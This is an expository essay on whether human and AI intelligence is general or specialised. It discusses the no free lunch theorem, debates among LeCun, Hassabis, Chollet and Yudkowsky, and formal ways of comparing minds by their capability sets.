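People and AI models often find different things difficult. In the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, people solved about 81% of pattern puzzles made of pictures but only 43 to 44% of those made of letters and symbols, while the models generally did better with text. People and models also had trouble with different parts of the box-searching task. People sometimes forgot which boxes they had opened, but did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record,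 yet several scored near zero on the hardest version with pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with pictures alone, and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text.

These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A more lasting finding is that a task's difficulty for people poorly predicts its difficulty for a model. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had a pattern of difficulty across versions of the tasks that matched people's about as closely as people's patterns matched one another.

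*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tried to measure this unevenness. It defined artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities to choose ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now out of date, so their scores are mainly useful as an example of how uneven a model's abilities can be.

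The averages depend on weighting all ten areas equally and on a list of abilities that psychologists drew up by studying people. In people these abilities correlate, so someone who is excellent at mathematics but cannot store any new memories is extremely unusual, and usually has a brain injury. A model can have the same combination because its design gives it no way to store new information after training.

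Factor analysis would not reveal this weakness if every model in a collection shared it, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did. The general factor could account for 90% of the differences between the models even if all of them lacked an ability that almost every person has.

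## Whether human intelligence is general or only human

*A Definition of AGI* treats a well-educated adult as the standard of general intelligence, but some researchers doubt that human abilities are general. They think that people have a particular collection of abilities, suited to the lives of their ancestors, and call it general because they cannot imagine much outside it. Others reply that people used these same abilities to travel to the Moon, a task their ancestors never faced.

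Whether human intelligence is general depends partly on what "general" means. Generality is competence over a wide range of tasks, so a mind can have more or less of it. Universality would be competence over every task that can be learned or computed. Nobody in this dispute thinks that people are universal in practice, but much of the evidence against calling them general is only evidence that they are not universal.

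### Abilities that suited our ancestors

Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive and have children. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that this distorts our sense of which tasks are hard. Walking across a cluttered room feels effortless and chess feels difficult, yet engineers found it much easier to build a chess program than a robot that walks well. Computer scientists call this mismatch Moravec's paradox.

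One of Goldfeder's co-authors is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever. Programs that are not especially hard to write play far better than Carlsen, so Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun has attributed this limit to memory, because a player has to follow many branching lines of play and people cannot keep enough of them in mind.

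The example shows that people play chess much less well than is possible, but how well a mind does one task is separate from how many tasks it can do. A decathlete would lose most events to specialists but is more versatile than they are.

Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. If many people ran a sprint and a marathon, swam, did sit-ups and threw basketballs, their results would probably all correlate, and a general factor would appear. But a high score on that factor would not mean that someone could survive on Venus. Chollet thinks human thought has similar limits. People cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. They are good at puzzles about fitting flat shapes together, worse when the shapes are solid, and almost unable to solve them in four dimensions.

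His most telling example compares two route-finding tasks. People shown a few points on a page can quickly find a route through all of them that is close to the shortest. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point not yet visited. The instructions are nearly the same, but only the first task resembles finding one's way around.

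Intelligence tests do not reveal the limits that all people share, because their designers choose tasks that people can do. Even if a designer included a task that no person could do, everyone would get the same score on it, so it could not affect g.

LeCun also argues that people cannot notice most of what they are missing. According to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, he told an audience that the only problems we can imagine are the ones we can imagine. We can measure the temperature and pressure of a gas, but we do not know how each molecule is moving, and that movement could contain patterns we cannot perceive.

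This explains why people would feel that their intelligence is general even if it were not, so the feeling is poor evidence of generality. But the explanation does not show that human intelligence is narrow, and people have worked around some of their blind spots. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but mathematicians can calculate that it has 16 corners.

### The scrambled optic nerve

LeCun's best-known argument is a thought experiment from the AI Podcast interview *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is certain that the child would never see as well as other people. Cells in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours. This normally works because neighbouring fibres carry signals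 from neighbouring points in view, but the operation would scatter those signals.

Nobody has tried this, but the reasoning is plausible. The specialisation is useful because a learning program that expects neighbouring points to be related would usually need fewer examples to learn from ordinary pictures than one that assumes nothing about which points are neighbours. The program without that assumption would do equally well with scrambled and ordinary pictures.

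A system designed for one kind of data can still be useful for others. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) arranged numbers from tables on subjects such as airline delays as if they were pixels, and gave them to neural networks designed for vision. The data had no spatial structure, yet the networks learned rules that worked on new cases.

The visual cortex is also only part of a mind. An adult with a scrambled optic nerve could, with the right equipment, record which fibres tend to fire together, infer which come from neighbouring points, and write a program to reorder the picture. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar point about bodies in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had doubted that a human brain could learn to control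 an octopus's body, and Yudkowsky replied that people at a console could probably learn to operate an octopus-like robot, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

LeCun adds a calculation to show that the visual cortex could learn only a minute fraction of the possible rules for recognising something. If each of the million fibres is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. A rule assigns yes or no to every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. In the interview, LeCun gives the number of patterns as the number of rules, which is far too low.

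Listing the answers for a typical rule with a million binary inputs would take 2^1,000,000 entries. That number has about 301,000 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. No brain or computer could store such a list. The calculation therefore rules out universality for every physical system, but it gives no reason to think that people are more specialised than octopuses.

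### Abilities that get in each other's way

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has another reason for denying that general intelligence exists. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, she says that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners.

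Conflicts like this are compatible with the positive manifold. A family can't spend the same money on both its house and its car, yet families with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars, because some families have much more to spend. Two abilities could likewise compete within each mind and still correlate positively across a population.

Trade-offs could make specialists more effective than generalists. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, imagines a mind with separate scores for social, spatial and scientific ability, whose power is the three scores multiplied together. Scores of 10, 10 and 10 give a power of 1,000, while 20, 20 and 5 give 2,000, and 100, 5 and 5 give 2,500. If all three minds take the same effort to build, the most lopsided is the most powerful, even though the formula penalises weakness in any area. If they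 took different amounts of effort, the balanced mind could be the best design, so the example shows only that a generalist need not be.

A trade-off between human abilities may also have causes that other minds do not share. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that the constraints on evolved brains do not limit artificial ones. For example, a developer could keep one copy of a program stable for planning while another copy went on learning, whereas a child has to use the same brain for both.

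### The no free lunch theorem

Chollet, like Goldfeder and colleagues, appeals to the no free lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996. According to the theorem, every learning method gets an average of exactly 50% of unseen cases right across all possible yes/no problems.

A small example shows why. Suppose the question is whether it rains on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Each day has two possible answers, so there are eight possible ways to assign yes or no to the three days. A learner sees the answers for Monday and Tuesday and has to guess Wednesday's. One method guesses that Wednesday will be the same as Tuesday, and another guesses the opposite:

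| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |

Each method is right four times out of eight. No method can do better, because the rows come in pairs that agree about Monday and Tuesday but differ about Wednesday. Whatever a method predicts from the first two days, it will be right for one row of each pair and wrong for the other.

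The theorem depends on treating all eight rows as equally likely, as if a fair coin toss decided each day's weather. On that assumption, the past is no guide to the future. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, points out that even if the sky had been blue for a thousand years, it would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

Real weather tends to persist. Suppose each day has a 90% chance of being like the day before. All eight rows are still possible, but rain on all three days now has a probability of 40.5%, and rain on Tuesday alone 0.5%. Guessing "same as Tuesday" is now right 90% of the time, and guessing the opposite 10%.

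Learning across many fields requires regularities that those fields share. Goldblum and colleagues measure regularity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A short program can print a million alternating ones and zeros, but the chance that a list of a million coin tosses can be shortened by 20 or more binary digits is at most about one in half a million. They found that real data sets from varied fields can be shortened far more than random data. They also found that neural networks, even untrained language models, favour simple patterns. This preference for simplicity is an assumption about the world, but it is useful in many fields.

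Yudkowsky uses coins to show how one learner can be more general than another. This simplified version gives the share of correct guesses that three methods would make after seeing many earlier throws:

| Sequence | Always guess heads | Guess the more common side so far | Also look for repeating patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 73% of the time, at random | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Heads 7% of the time, at random | 7% | 93% | 93% |
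| Heads, tails, tails, repeated | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The pattern-seeker does at least as well as the others on all four sequences, and when a sequence has no pattern, looking for one does not make its guesses worse. It would do badly on other sequences, as the theorem requires. An opponent who knew its method could always choose the side it was not going to guess. In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, Steven Byrnes notes that some sequences would keep even an idealised learner with unlimited computing power below chance forever. A learner rarely faces such a sequence outside games and conflicts. The weather, for example, does not depend on anyone's forecast.

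Goldfeder and colleagues reasonably use the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They also argue that a system with limited energy will do better by concentrating on a few tasks, as the protein-folding program AlphaFold did. However, they accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they conflict. How much a generalist loses therefore depends on the tasks and cannot be determined from the theorem alone. In Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, Yudkowsky argues that the theorem applies to human brains too, so it cannot rule out a machine as general as a person.

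We also cannot work out from mathematics alone which regularities to expect. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), Wolpert criticises a proposal to treat every overall frequency of ones and zeros as equally likely in advance, because experiments in statistical physics contradict it.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun argued on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in reply that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The Decoder quotes both in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

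Hassabis accepted that any finite system must be specialised to some degree for what it is learning, but he argued that brains are extremely general. In theory, he said, a system like the brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called the brain an approximate Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Hassabis acknowledged that people play chess imperfectly, but he was more impressed that they had invented it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

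Goldfeder and colleagues replied in their 2026 paper that they doubt the brain is approximately a Turing machine. They argue that even if it were, people could still handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, because their memory, time and attention are finite.

Comparing a person to a Turing machine proves little about whether human intelligence is general. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program by hand, but at one step per second, a billion steps would take about 32 years. Being able to carry out any program also doesn't mean being able to find the right one. The computers that ran Deep Blue could have run any other program that fitted in their memory, but Deep Blue could play only chess.

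The reply about finite memory and time is an argument only against universality. It applies equally to a person, a mouse and a supercomputer, so we can't use it to judge whether one of them is more general than another. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is more relevant, because people invented chess without having evolved to do it.

### What people can do that chimpanzees cannot

Yudkowsky's main argument for general intelligence starts from the fact that people can learn to sail ships, work metal, prove theorems and launch rockets, while chimpanzees can do none of this. Our ancestors did not build rockets, so natural selection cannot have given us a separate instinct for it. It would be a remarkable coincidence if dozens of unrelated abilities had all improved in one species but not in its close relatives. More probably, these tasks share some mental work, and human brains are better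 at it.

In Yudkowsky's view, the shared part need not be a single ability. It could include a bigger brain, several better ways of learning and other changes, as long as they help with many tasks. Someone who accepts process overlap theory could therefore agree with his conclusion, which is weaker than the claim that each mind has one general ability.

The argument also does not rely on g. Yudkowsky suggests that people who wanted to build the first aeroplane should have asked how birds stay in the air at all, rather than why some pigeons fly faster than others. Wings, like the identical engines in the hundred cars, would not show up in the differences between pigeons.

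He gives a genetic reason for expecting people to share the same basic mental machinery. Suppose an ability needs ten genes, each present independently in half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so selection could rarely favour the complete set. Complex abilities must therefore evolve in steps, with each part becoming common before others depend on it. If so, the differences between people are mostly small variations on a common design, and even the most exceptional people tell us little about what other designs could do.

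*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the argument to other animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles deep, but people have flown faster and gone deeper in machines they designed. This partly answers the complaint that people judge intelligence by tasks that suit them, since flying and deep diving are specialities of other animals.

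The website describes generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue could not even play draughts, whereas a variant of the algorithm behind the Go program AlphaGo also learned chess and Atari games. The website uses the example of two newcomers to a town to show how one kind of learning can serve many purposes. One memorises the routes she needs, while the other learns the map. If they have 20 places to visit, there are 380 possible journeys between them, counting each direction separately. The woman who knows the map can work out any of these journeys and find another way if a road is closed.

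The comparison makes a common capacity easier to imagine, but it does not show that brains have one. By the website's own account, there is still no mature formal theory of generality. No one designed and built an airliner alone, so achievements that seem to show the power of a human mind may depend more on what people have learned from one another.

### Language and accumulated culture

In the article that quotes Gopnik, the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan points out that many schoolchildren now learn calculus or computer programming, which no one could do a few hundred years ago. People have since accumulated more knowledge and changed what they teach, so this does not mean that the children are more intelligent than adults were then.

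A small advantage in passing on knowledge could eventually produce an enormous difference in achievement. Suppose each generation of one species adds 3% to its useful knowledge and loses 2% of it through forgetting and poor teaching, for a net gain of about 1%. After 400 generations, or roughly 10,000 years, it would know more than 50 times as much. A second species that made discoveries just as quickly but lost 3% per generation would hardly have advanced. An observer who saw only the results might think the first species was vastly better at solving problems.

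Chollet went further in the essay that Yudkowsky answered, writing that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence, and that most of our intelligence is in our civilisation, not in our brains. Yudkowsky replied that the visual cortex also fails to develop properly without light, but nobody concludes that the ability to see is stored in the light. Children have always grown up among other people, so evolution could produce brains that rely on this. Chollet himself described the evidence about children raised without human culture as scarce, and children who grow up in isolation have usually also been severely neglected.

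Yudkowsky also doubts that groups are as powerful as the cultural explanation suggests. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online. The game shows how inefficiently people can combine their thinking, but it is weak evidence about culture, because Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's chess. A better example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days without studying human games and became far better than any person, so great skill does not always require accumulated human knowledge. However, unlike most of what people learn, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which made it possible to practise millions of times without a teacher.

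Culture cannot be the whole explanation either. Chimpanzees raised by people from infancy do not learn algebra, so human brains must differ in some way that lets them absorb so much. The difference might be a specialised talent for learning from others, which would fit the finding that toddlers beat apes on social tasks but not on physical ones. This talent could have very general effects, because people can teach each other anything they can explain or demonstrate.

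Language is an obvious candidate, since it lets people learn about things they have never seen. It may also help them keep track of a complicated plan. But being good at language is not enough, since Christopher, the savant with an exceptional gift for languages, could not look after himself. Human cases are imperfect evidence about how humans came to differ from other species, because even people with poor language grow up among others who speak.

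These explanations are compatible. Better learning would let people invent more, language would help them share their inventions, and a larger stock of inventions would make learning more worthwhile. We cannot determine how much each contributed by comparing people with chimpanzees, because people have all of these advantages at once.

### One ability that produces many

Armstrong accepts that general intelligence is possible but suspects it is much harder to achieve than people assume. He notes that people would be very bad at predicting what a randomly chosen complicated program would do, and that they succeed mainly when a problem comes in a form that suits human learning. He therefore thinks g describes correlated human abilities and does not show that people are intelligent across all domains.

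Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected in the comments that nothing with limited computing power could predict the behaviour of random programs. He also asked why, if general learners are a poor way to get specialists, people can specialise in hundreds of fields that evolution never produced a specialist for, such as chemical engineering. Armstrong replied that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot, and that human societies took a long time to become powerful, with each generation building on the work of earlier ones.

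Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI, suggests a compromise in a comment. The closest thing to a general intelligence module might be a module for acquiring skills, which would not be very intelligent by itself but could produce specialised abilities for different fields. Sotala thinks its success in a new field would depend on whether the person can translate that field into a form the brain already handles well, such as space or social relationships.

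This would explain why people can learn so many things and still have such odd weaknesses. They are good at finding short routes but bad at finding long ones because only the first problem fits their sense of space. Algebra lets them work with four dimensions by turning shapes into symbols they can handle one at a time. If the suggestion is right, people should learn an unfamiliar task much faster when someone shows them how to represent it in a familiar form, even if the task stays the same.

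If people have the skill-acquiring module that Sotala suggests, it would count as a general ability, because it would serve many tasks. But differences in the module need not explain g, since it might work about equally well in everyone.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about people than they appear to in their exchange. Both accept that human brains are specialised to some extent and that people can learn many things their ancestors never did. Chollet agrees, and calls it remarkable that bodies and minds that evolved for a few environments can also climb Mount Everest and solve problems in linear algebra. Whether to call this range of abilities "general" is mostly a question of what the word means.

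The same is true of some of the dispute about artificial general intelligence. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as expecting machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which many others would call AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace that goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to beat people at anything they can do and learn useful tasks that they cannot. Such a system would be more general than a person, although Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general".

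The psychologist Steven Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence itself meaningless, though he exempts g. He compares g to horsepower, which is a meaningful measurement but does not explain how a car moves. Anyone who says that people reached the Moon because they have general intelligence still has to explain what it consists of. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to look for shared mental work but does not identify that work.

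Other disagreements are about facts: whether apparently different tasks require the same mental work, how much of the human advantage would remain without accumulated culture, and how much skill a system loses by being able to do many things. The answers don't depend on what we call general, and researchers could make progress on all three questions by comparing how learners acquire new tasks.

LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about how to build such systems. Fortune (2026) reported in January that LeCun thought large language models would never reach humanlike intelligence, while Hassabis thought the AI systems of the time were "nowhere near" it. LeCun's prediction could be false whether or not human intelligence is general.

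### What broadly capable AI adds

In 2026, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead development of Google's Gemini models, said that AI models had become strong at programming and mathematics and that their reasoning kept getting more general. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Vinyals would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he thought they still could not learn from experience.

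Engineers once wrote very different programs for translating sentences, recognising pictures and proving theorems, and can now use much the same kind of neural network for all of them. This is good evidence against the idea that each field needs its own specially designed mind, and it is what we would expect if different fields share patterns that one learner can use.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that many of these models are specialised internally, because they send each input through only some of their parameters. But a system with specialised parts can still be general, just as a hospital can treat many diseases even though each doctor treats only a few. Internal specialisation matters more to whether the model has a single general ability, a question that is not settled by the benchmark correlations.

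The models are also evidence for part of the cultural explanation. They learned mostly from text and other material that people produced, and acquired skills in many fields without a human body or childhood. Evidently, a very different kind of learner can acquire a great deal of human ability from records alone. But because the models learned from human work, their breadth does not show that they could have developed those fields themselves. New discoveries are better evidence of that than exam scores, especially in fields where the model had little human work to build on.

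Most benchmarks cannot test whether human intelligence is narrow, because people wrote the questions and usually know how to check the answers. Researchers could use computers to generate tasks such as recognizing scrambled pictures, finding the longest routes and solving puzzles in four or more dimensions, then give people and AI models the same amount of practice. If some models learned these tasks as easily as recognizing ordinary pictures and finding short routes, while people did not, that would show that humans have limits not shared by every capable learner. If both had trouble with the same tasks, the tasks themselves might be hard, or the models might have picked up human habits from their training data.

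## Comparing minds by which capabilities they have

We can compare two minds by listing what each can do and checking whether one list includes the other, instead of putting all minds in one ranking. If an AI model could find the longest route through a set of points and no person could, the model would not necessarily be more intelligent than people, because people might be able to do other things that it could not.

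### Four possible outcomes

A mind's capability set contains every task, from a stated list or class, that the mind is capable of. The subset ordering compares two minds, A and B, by these sets:

- If A can do everything B can and something more, A is more intelligent than B.
- If B can do everything A can and something more, A is less intelligent than B.
- If they can do exactly the same tasks, they are equally intelligent.
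- If each can do something the other cannot, they are differently intelligent, or incomparable.

Here are six tasks for an adult who knows the rules of chess and has no tools, a trained dog, a program that only plays chess, and a pocket calculator:

| Task | Adult | Dog | Chess engine | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 12 and 7 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Multiply 317 by 913 in ten seconds | No | No | No | Yes |
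| Play a legal game of chess | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Beat the world chess champion | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fetch a named toy from another room | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Follow an hour-old scent trail | No | Yes | No | No |

The adult can do three of the tasks and the others can do two each, so counting would put the adult first. The subset ordering ranks none of them above another, because in each of the six pairs, each can do a task the other can't. If we removed the scent trail from the list, the adult would rank above the dog.

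If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. But two things that are each incomparable to a third may still be comparable to each other. For example, a pocket calculator and a scientific calculator are each incomparable to a dog, but the scientific calculator ranks above the pocket calculator because it can do everything the pocket calculator can and more.

The writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in The New Atlantis, argues that if intelligence had a single dimension, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. The subset ordering does give it a meaning, though a demanding one, since a mind would have to be able to do everything that people can do and something more.

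*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) argues that the idea of an optimal intelligence makes sense only if we can compare all forms of intelligence along one dimension or a few, an assumption it calls "commensurability". This claim seems too strong, because a mind that could do everything any other mind could do would be at the top of the subset ordering, even if most of the minds below it were incomparable with each other.

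### Yampolskiy's argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied this kind of comparison to people in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) and a slightly longer version, *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021). He imagines a company unveiling an AI system that can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company explains that the system has human-level intelligence, and that most people can't do those things either.

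Yampolskiy calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, which is closer to what this dispute usually calls universality. By this definition, people are not general if some other agent can learn even one task that no person can. His candidate tasks include working out a password from the sound of typing, estimating what someone's face looks like from their voice, and predicting from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. Specialised programs could already do these things in 2020.

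Showing that nobody could ever learn a task is harder than showing that nobody has. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast people process information and checking whether they could learn the task in 120 years, a generous human lifespan. If they couldn't, that would rule out the learning method assumed in the estimate, but someone might find a quicker one.

He describes people, dolphins, elephants and mice as general over different sets of domains that partly overlap. Animals cannot learn chess, but the human set does not contain the animal ones either, because people cannot learn to speak animal "languages". The 2021 version adds the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that, since dogs can smell odours and hear sounds that people cannot, there may also be thoughts that people cannot think.

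A dog's sense of smell is weak evidence about its mind, because a person might be able to follow a scent trail by eye if a device turned odours into colours on a screen. A nutcracker's memory for thousands of buried seeds is better evidence, because it does not depend on an unusual sense organ.

In 2019 Matthew Barnett asked whether humans are the most intelligent animals. Like LeCun, he pointed to human blind spots, warning in a passage Yampolskiy quotes that "we might not even be aware" of the kinds of mental ability at which we do badly. A list of abilities written by people will therefore tend to make it look as if humans have every ability that other animals have.

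Yampolskiy counts a mind as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it could learn everything learnable, so he treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. He infers that AI will go abruptly from human level to superintelligence. But that follows only from his definition of "AGI", which cannot settle how quickly AI systems will improve. He also argues that a single system combining the AI abilities of 2020 would outperform any person on average across all possible problems. Even if that were true, the system would not have been more intelligent than people in the subset sense, because people could do many things that no AI could do in 2020.

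### How the choice of tasks changes the result

Dividing a task into smaller ones can make two minds incomparable. If one person speaks only French and another only German, both fail the task "speak French and German", so they are equal on that task. If we list the languages separately, each person can do something the other cannot, and adding more tasks will never change that.

For long lists, incomparability is therefore the normal result unless abilities are strongly related. Suppose each of two minds has an even chance of being able to do each task, and no task is related to any other. For a given task there are four equally likely combinations, and only one of them (B can do it and A cannot) prevents A's set from containing B's. With n tasks, the probability that at least one set contains the other is

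2 × (3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ

where the last term avoids counting identical sets twice. This is 72% for three tasks, 11% for ten and about 0.04% for thirty.

The choice of pass mark can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Ana scores 90 on arithmetic and 40 on drawing, and Ben scores 60 on both. With a pass mark of 30, both pass both tests, so they tie. With a pass mark of 50, Ben passes both and Ana passes only arithmetic, so Ben ranks higher. With a pass mark of 70, Ana still passes arithmetic and Ben passes neither, so Ana ranks higher. The ranking can reverse only because each of them has the higher score on one test. If Ana scored at least as high as Ben on both, no pass mark would rank Ben above her.

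Time and tools can have just as large an effect. Most adults cannot multiply 317 by 913 in ten seconds, but they can with a pencil and a few minutes. If we allow that, the adult in the table ranks above the calculator. If we allow a laptop, the adult can also run the chess engine.

*Extended Intelligence* treats intelligence as a property of an agent in a context. In its example, Otto relies on a notebook and reaches his goals more often with it than without it, so by this measure he is more intelligent with the notebook. The paper acknowledges that if intelligence belongs to an agent in one exact context, any tiny change of context creates a new subject to measure. It proposes deciding in advance which features can vary without changing the subject.

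Stating the resources that a capability requires serves the same purpose, but someone still has to choose which resources to include. An employer may care what a person can do with a laptop, whereas a psychologist studying memory would test the person without one.

It also matters whether we ask what a mind can do now or what it can learn. A newborn baby can do none of the six tasks in the table, so the calculator ranks above the baby by current ability. But the baby can eventually learn at least three of them, while the calculator can learn nothing. If we ask about learning, we also have to decide how much time and what kind of teaching to allow. A person raised by bears, or a bear raised by people, would probably do poorly compared with the species that raised it.

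### The password problem

A more serious weakness of the subset ordering is that trivial differences make almost any two minds incomparable. A toddler who has secretly hidden a toy can say where it is, which Einstein could not. If Ana and Ben each have a secret password, each can do something the other cannot, so they are incomparable even if Ana is better than Ben at everything else.

The same problem arises when minds test one another. A Poggio Lab blog post proposes a "Turing ordering" of AI models, in which models question and imitate each other, and suggests that a more intelligent model would need all the other's capabilities "and then some". If one model could imitate another perfectly but the other could not imitate it, that would be good evidence that the first could do more. But a model that doesn't know another's secret password cannot imitate it perfectly, because a questioner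 could ask for the password.

Comparing minds by what they can learn, instead of what they know, solves the ordinary version of the problem, because Ben could easily learn Ana's password if somebody told him. It does not help if nobody will tell him and he has only one attempt to guess it.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, compare policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions, across environments that respond to those actions with rewards. One policy beats another outright if it earns at least as much in every environment and more in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy beats any other outright when every computable environment is included.

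Protecting a policy from a rival starts with finding a situation in which the two would act differently. A "buddy environment" is then constructed that leads the agent to this situation. If the agent takes the policy's action there, it receives the maximum reward forever; otherwise it receives nothing forever, so it has only one chance to choose correctly. Any policy can be protected this way, even a policy of doing nothing.

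These environments are artificial but not especially complicated. Leike and Hutter point out that the argument also works for much smaller classes, in which each environment has only finitely many states. Excluding the most complex environments would therefore not be enough to make the ordering useful.

An earlier definition avoids the difficulty by averaging. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) calls one policy at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward is at least as high in every circumstance. The expected reward is an average over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Unlike under the subset ordering, a few buddy environments therefore cannot keep a bad policy from being ranked below a better one. By this definition, the most intelligent agent is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no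 computer could run.

### Whether one mind could contain all the others

If a list of tasks is finite and each task has a program that can do it, one system can in principle do them all by storing those programs and running the right one for each task. But Yampolskiy's AGI would have to learn anything that any agent could learn, and there are infinitely many possible agents.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg studies programs that read a sequence of ones and zeros and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg shows that for every such predictor, another program can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. This second program computes each prediction and outputs the opposite digit, like the opponent in the coin-guessing example.

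One simple predictor guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. Suppose we always write the digit it didn't guess. It starts by guessing 0, so we write 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1 and we write 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 and we write 1. The sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor gets every digit wrong. A predictor that expects the digits to alternate would get nearly all of them right.

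The same construction works against any predictor that a computer can run. The resulting sequence is always computable, so some other predictor can learn it by running the program that generates it. So no computable predictor can learn everything that other predictors can, even with unlimited time and data.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who showed in 1963 that no prediction method can both detect every computable pattern and be computable itself. A weighted mixture of all computable predictors detects every such pattern. However long the sequence, the mixture's total loss (a measure of how far its probabilities were from the truth) exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most an amount set by that predictor's weight. For a weight of 1/1,000, that amount is about 10 bits. But the mixture is not computable, so it exists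 only as a mathematical definition.

We can combine any two predictors into one that learns every sequence either of them can learn. The combined program runs both, counts their mistakes, and follows the one that has made fewer. If either eventually stops making mistakes, the combined program will too. Since no predictor can learn every sequence, we can always improve one by combining it with another that learns a sequence it cannot. So for any predictor, there is a more intelligent one in the subset sense. However, Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence that programs of up to n bits can generate must itself contain roughly n bits.

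For some kinds of learning, combining two learners into one can be impossible. *Team and Probabilistic Learning* describes a model in which a learner sees more and more of a sequence of whole numbers and must settle on a program that generates all of it. One learner might handle every sequence whose first number is the code of a program that generates it, by reading the code. Another might handle every sequence that is zero from some point on, by guessing that all the numbers it has not seen are zero. Lenore and Manuel Blum proved that no single computable learner can handle both collections. Counting mistakes does not work here because a guessed program may run forever without producing an answer, and the learner may have no way to tell that it will.

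*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) reaches the opposite result for a model by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whose work on efficient learning Yampolskiy cites. In Valiant's model, the learner studies examples of a category, can ask whether particular cases belong to it, and only has to be approximately right. If one learner can master one class of categories and another can master a different class, a third can master both. It runs both methods and discards a method if the examples rule out its class.

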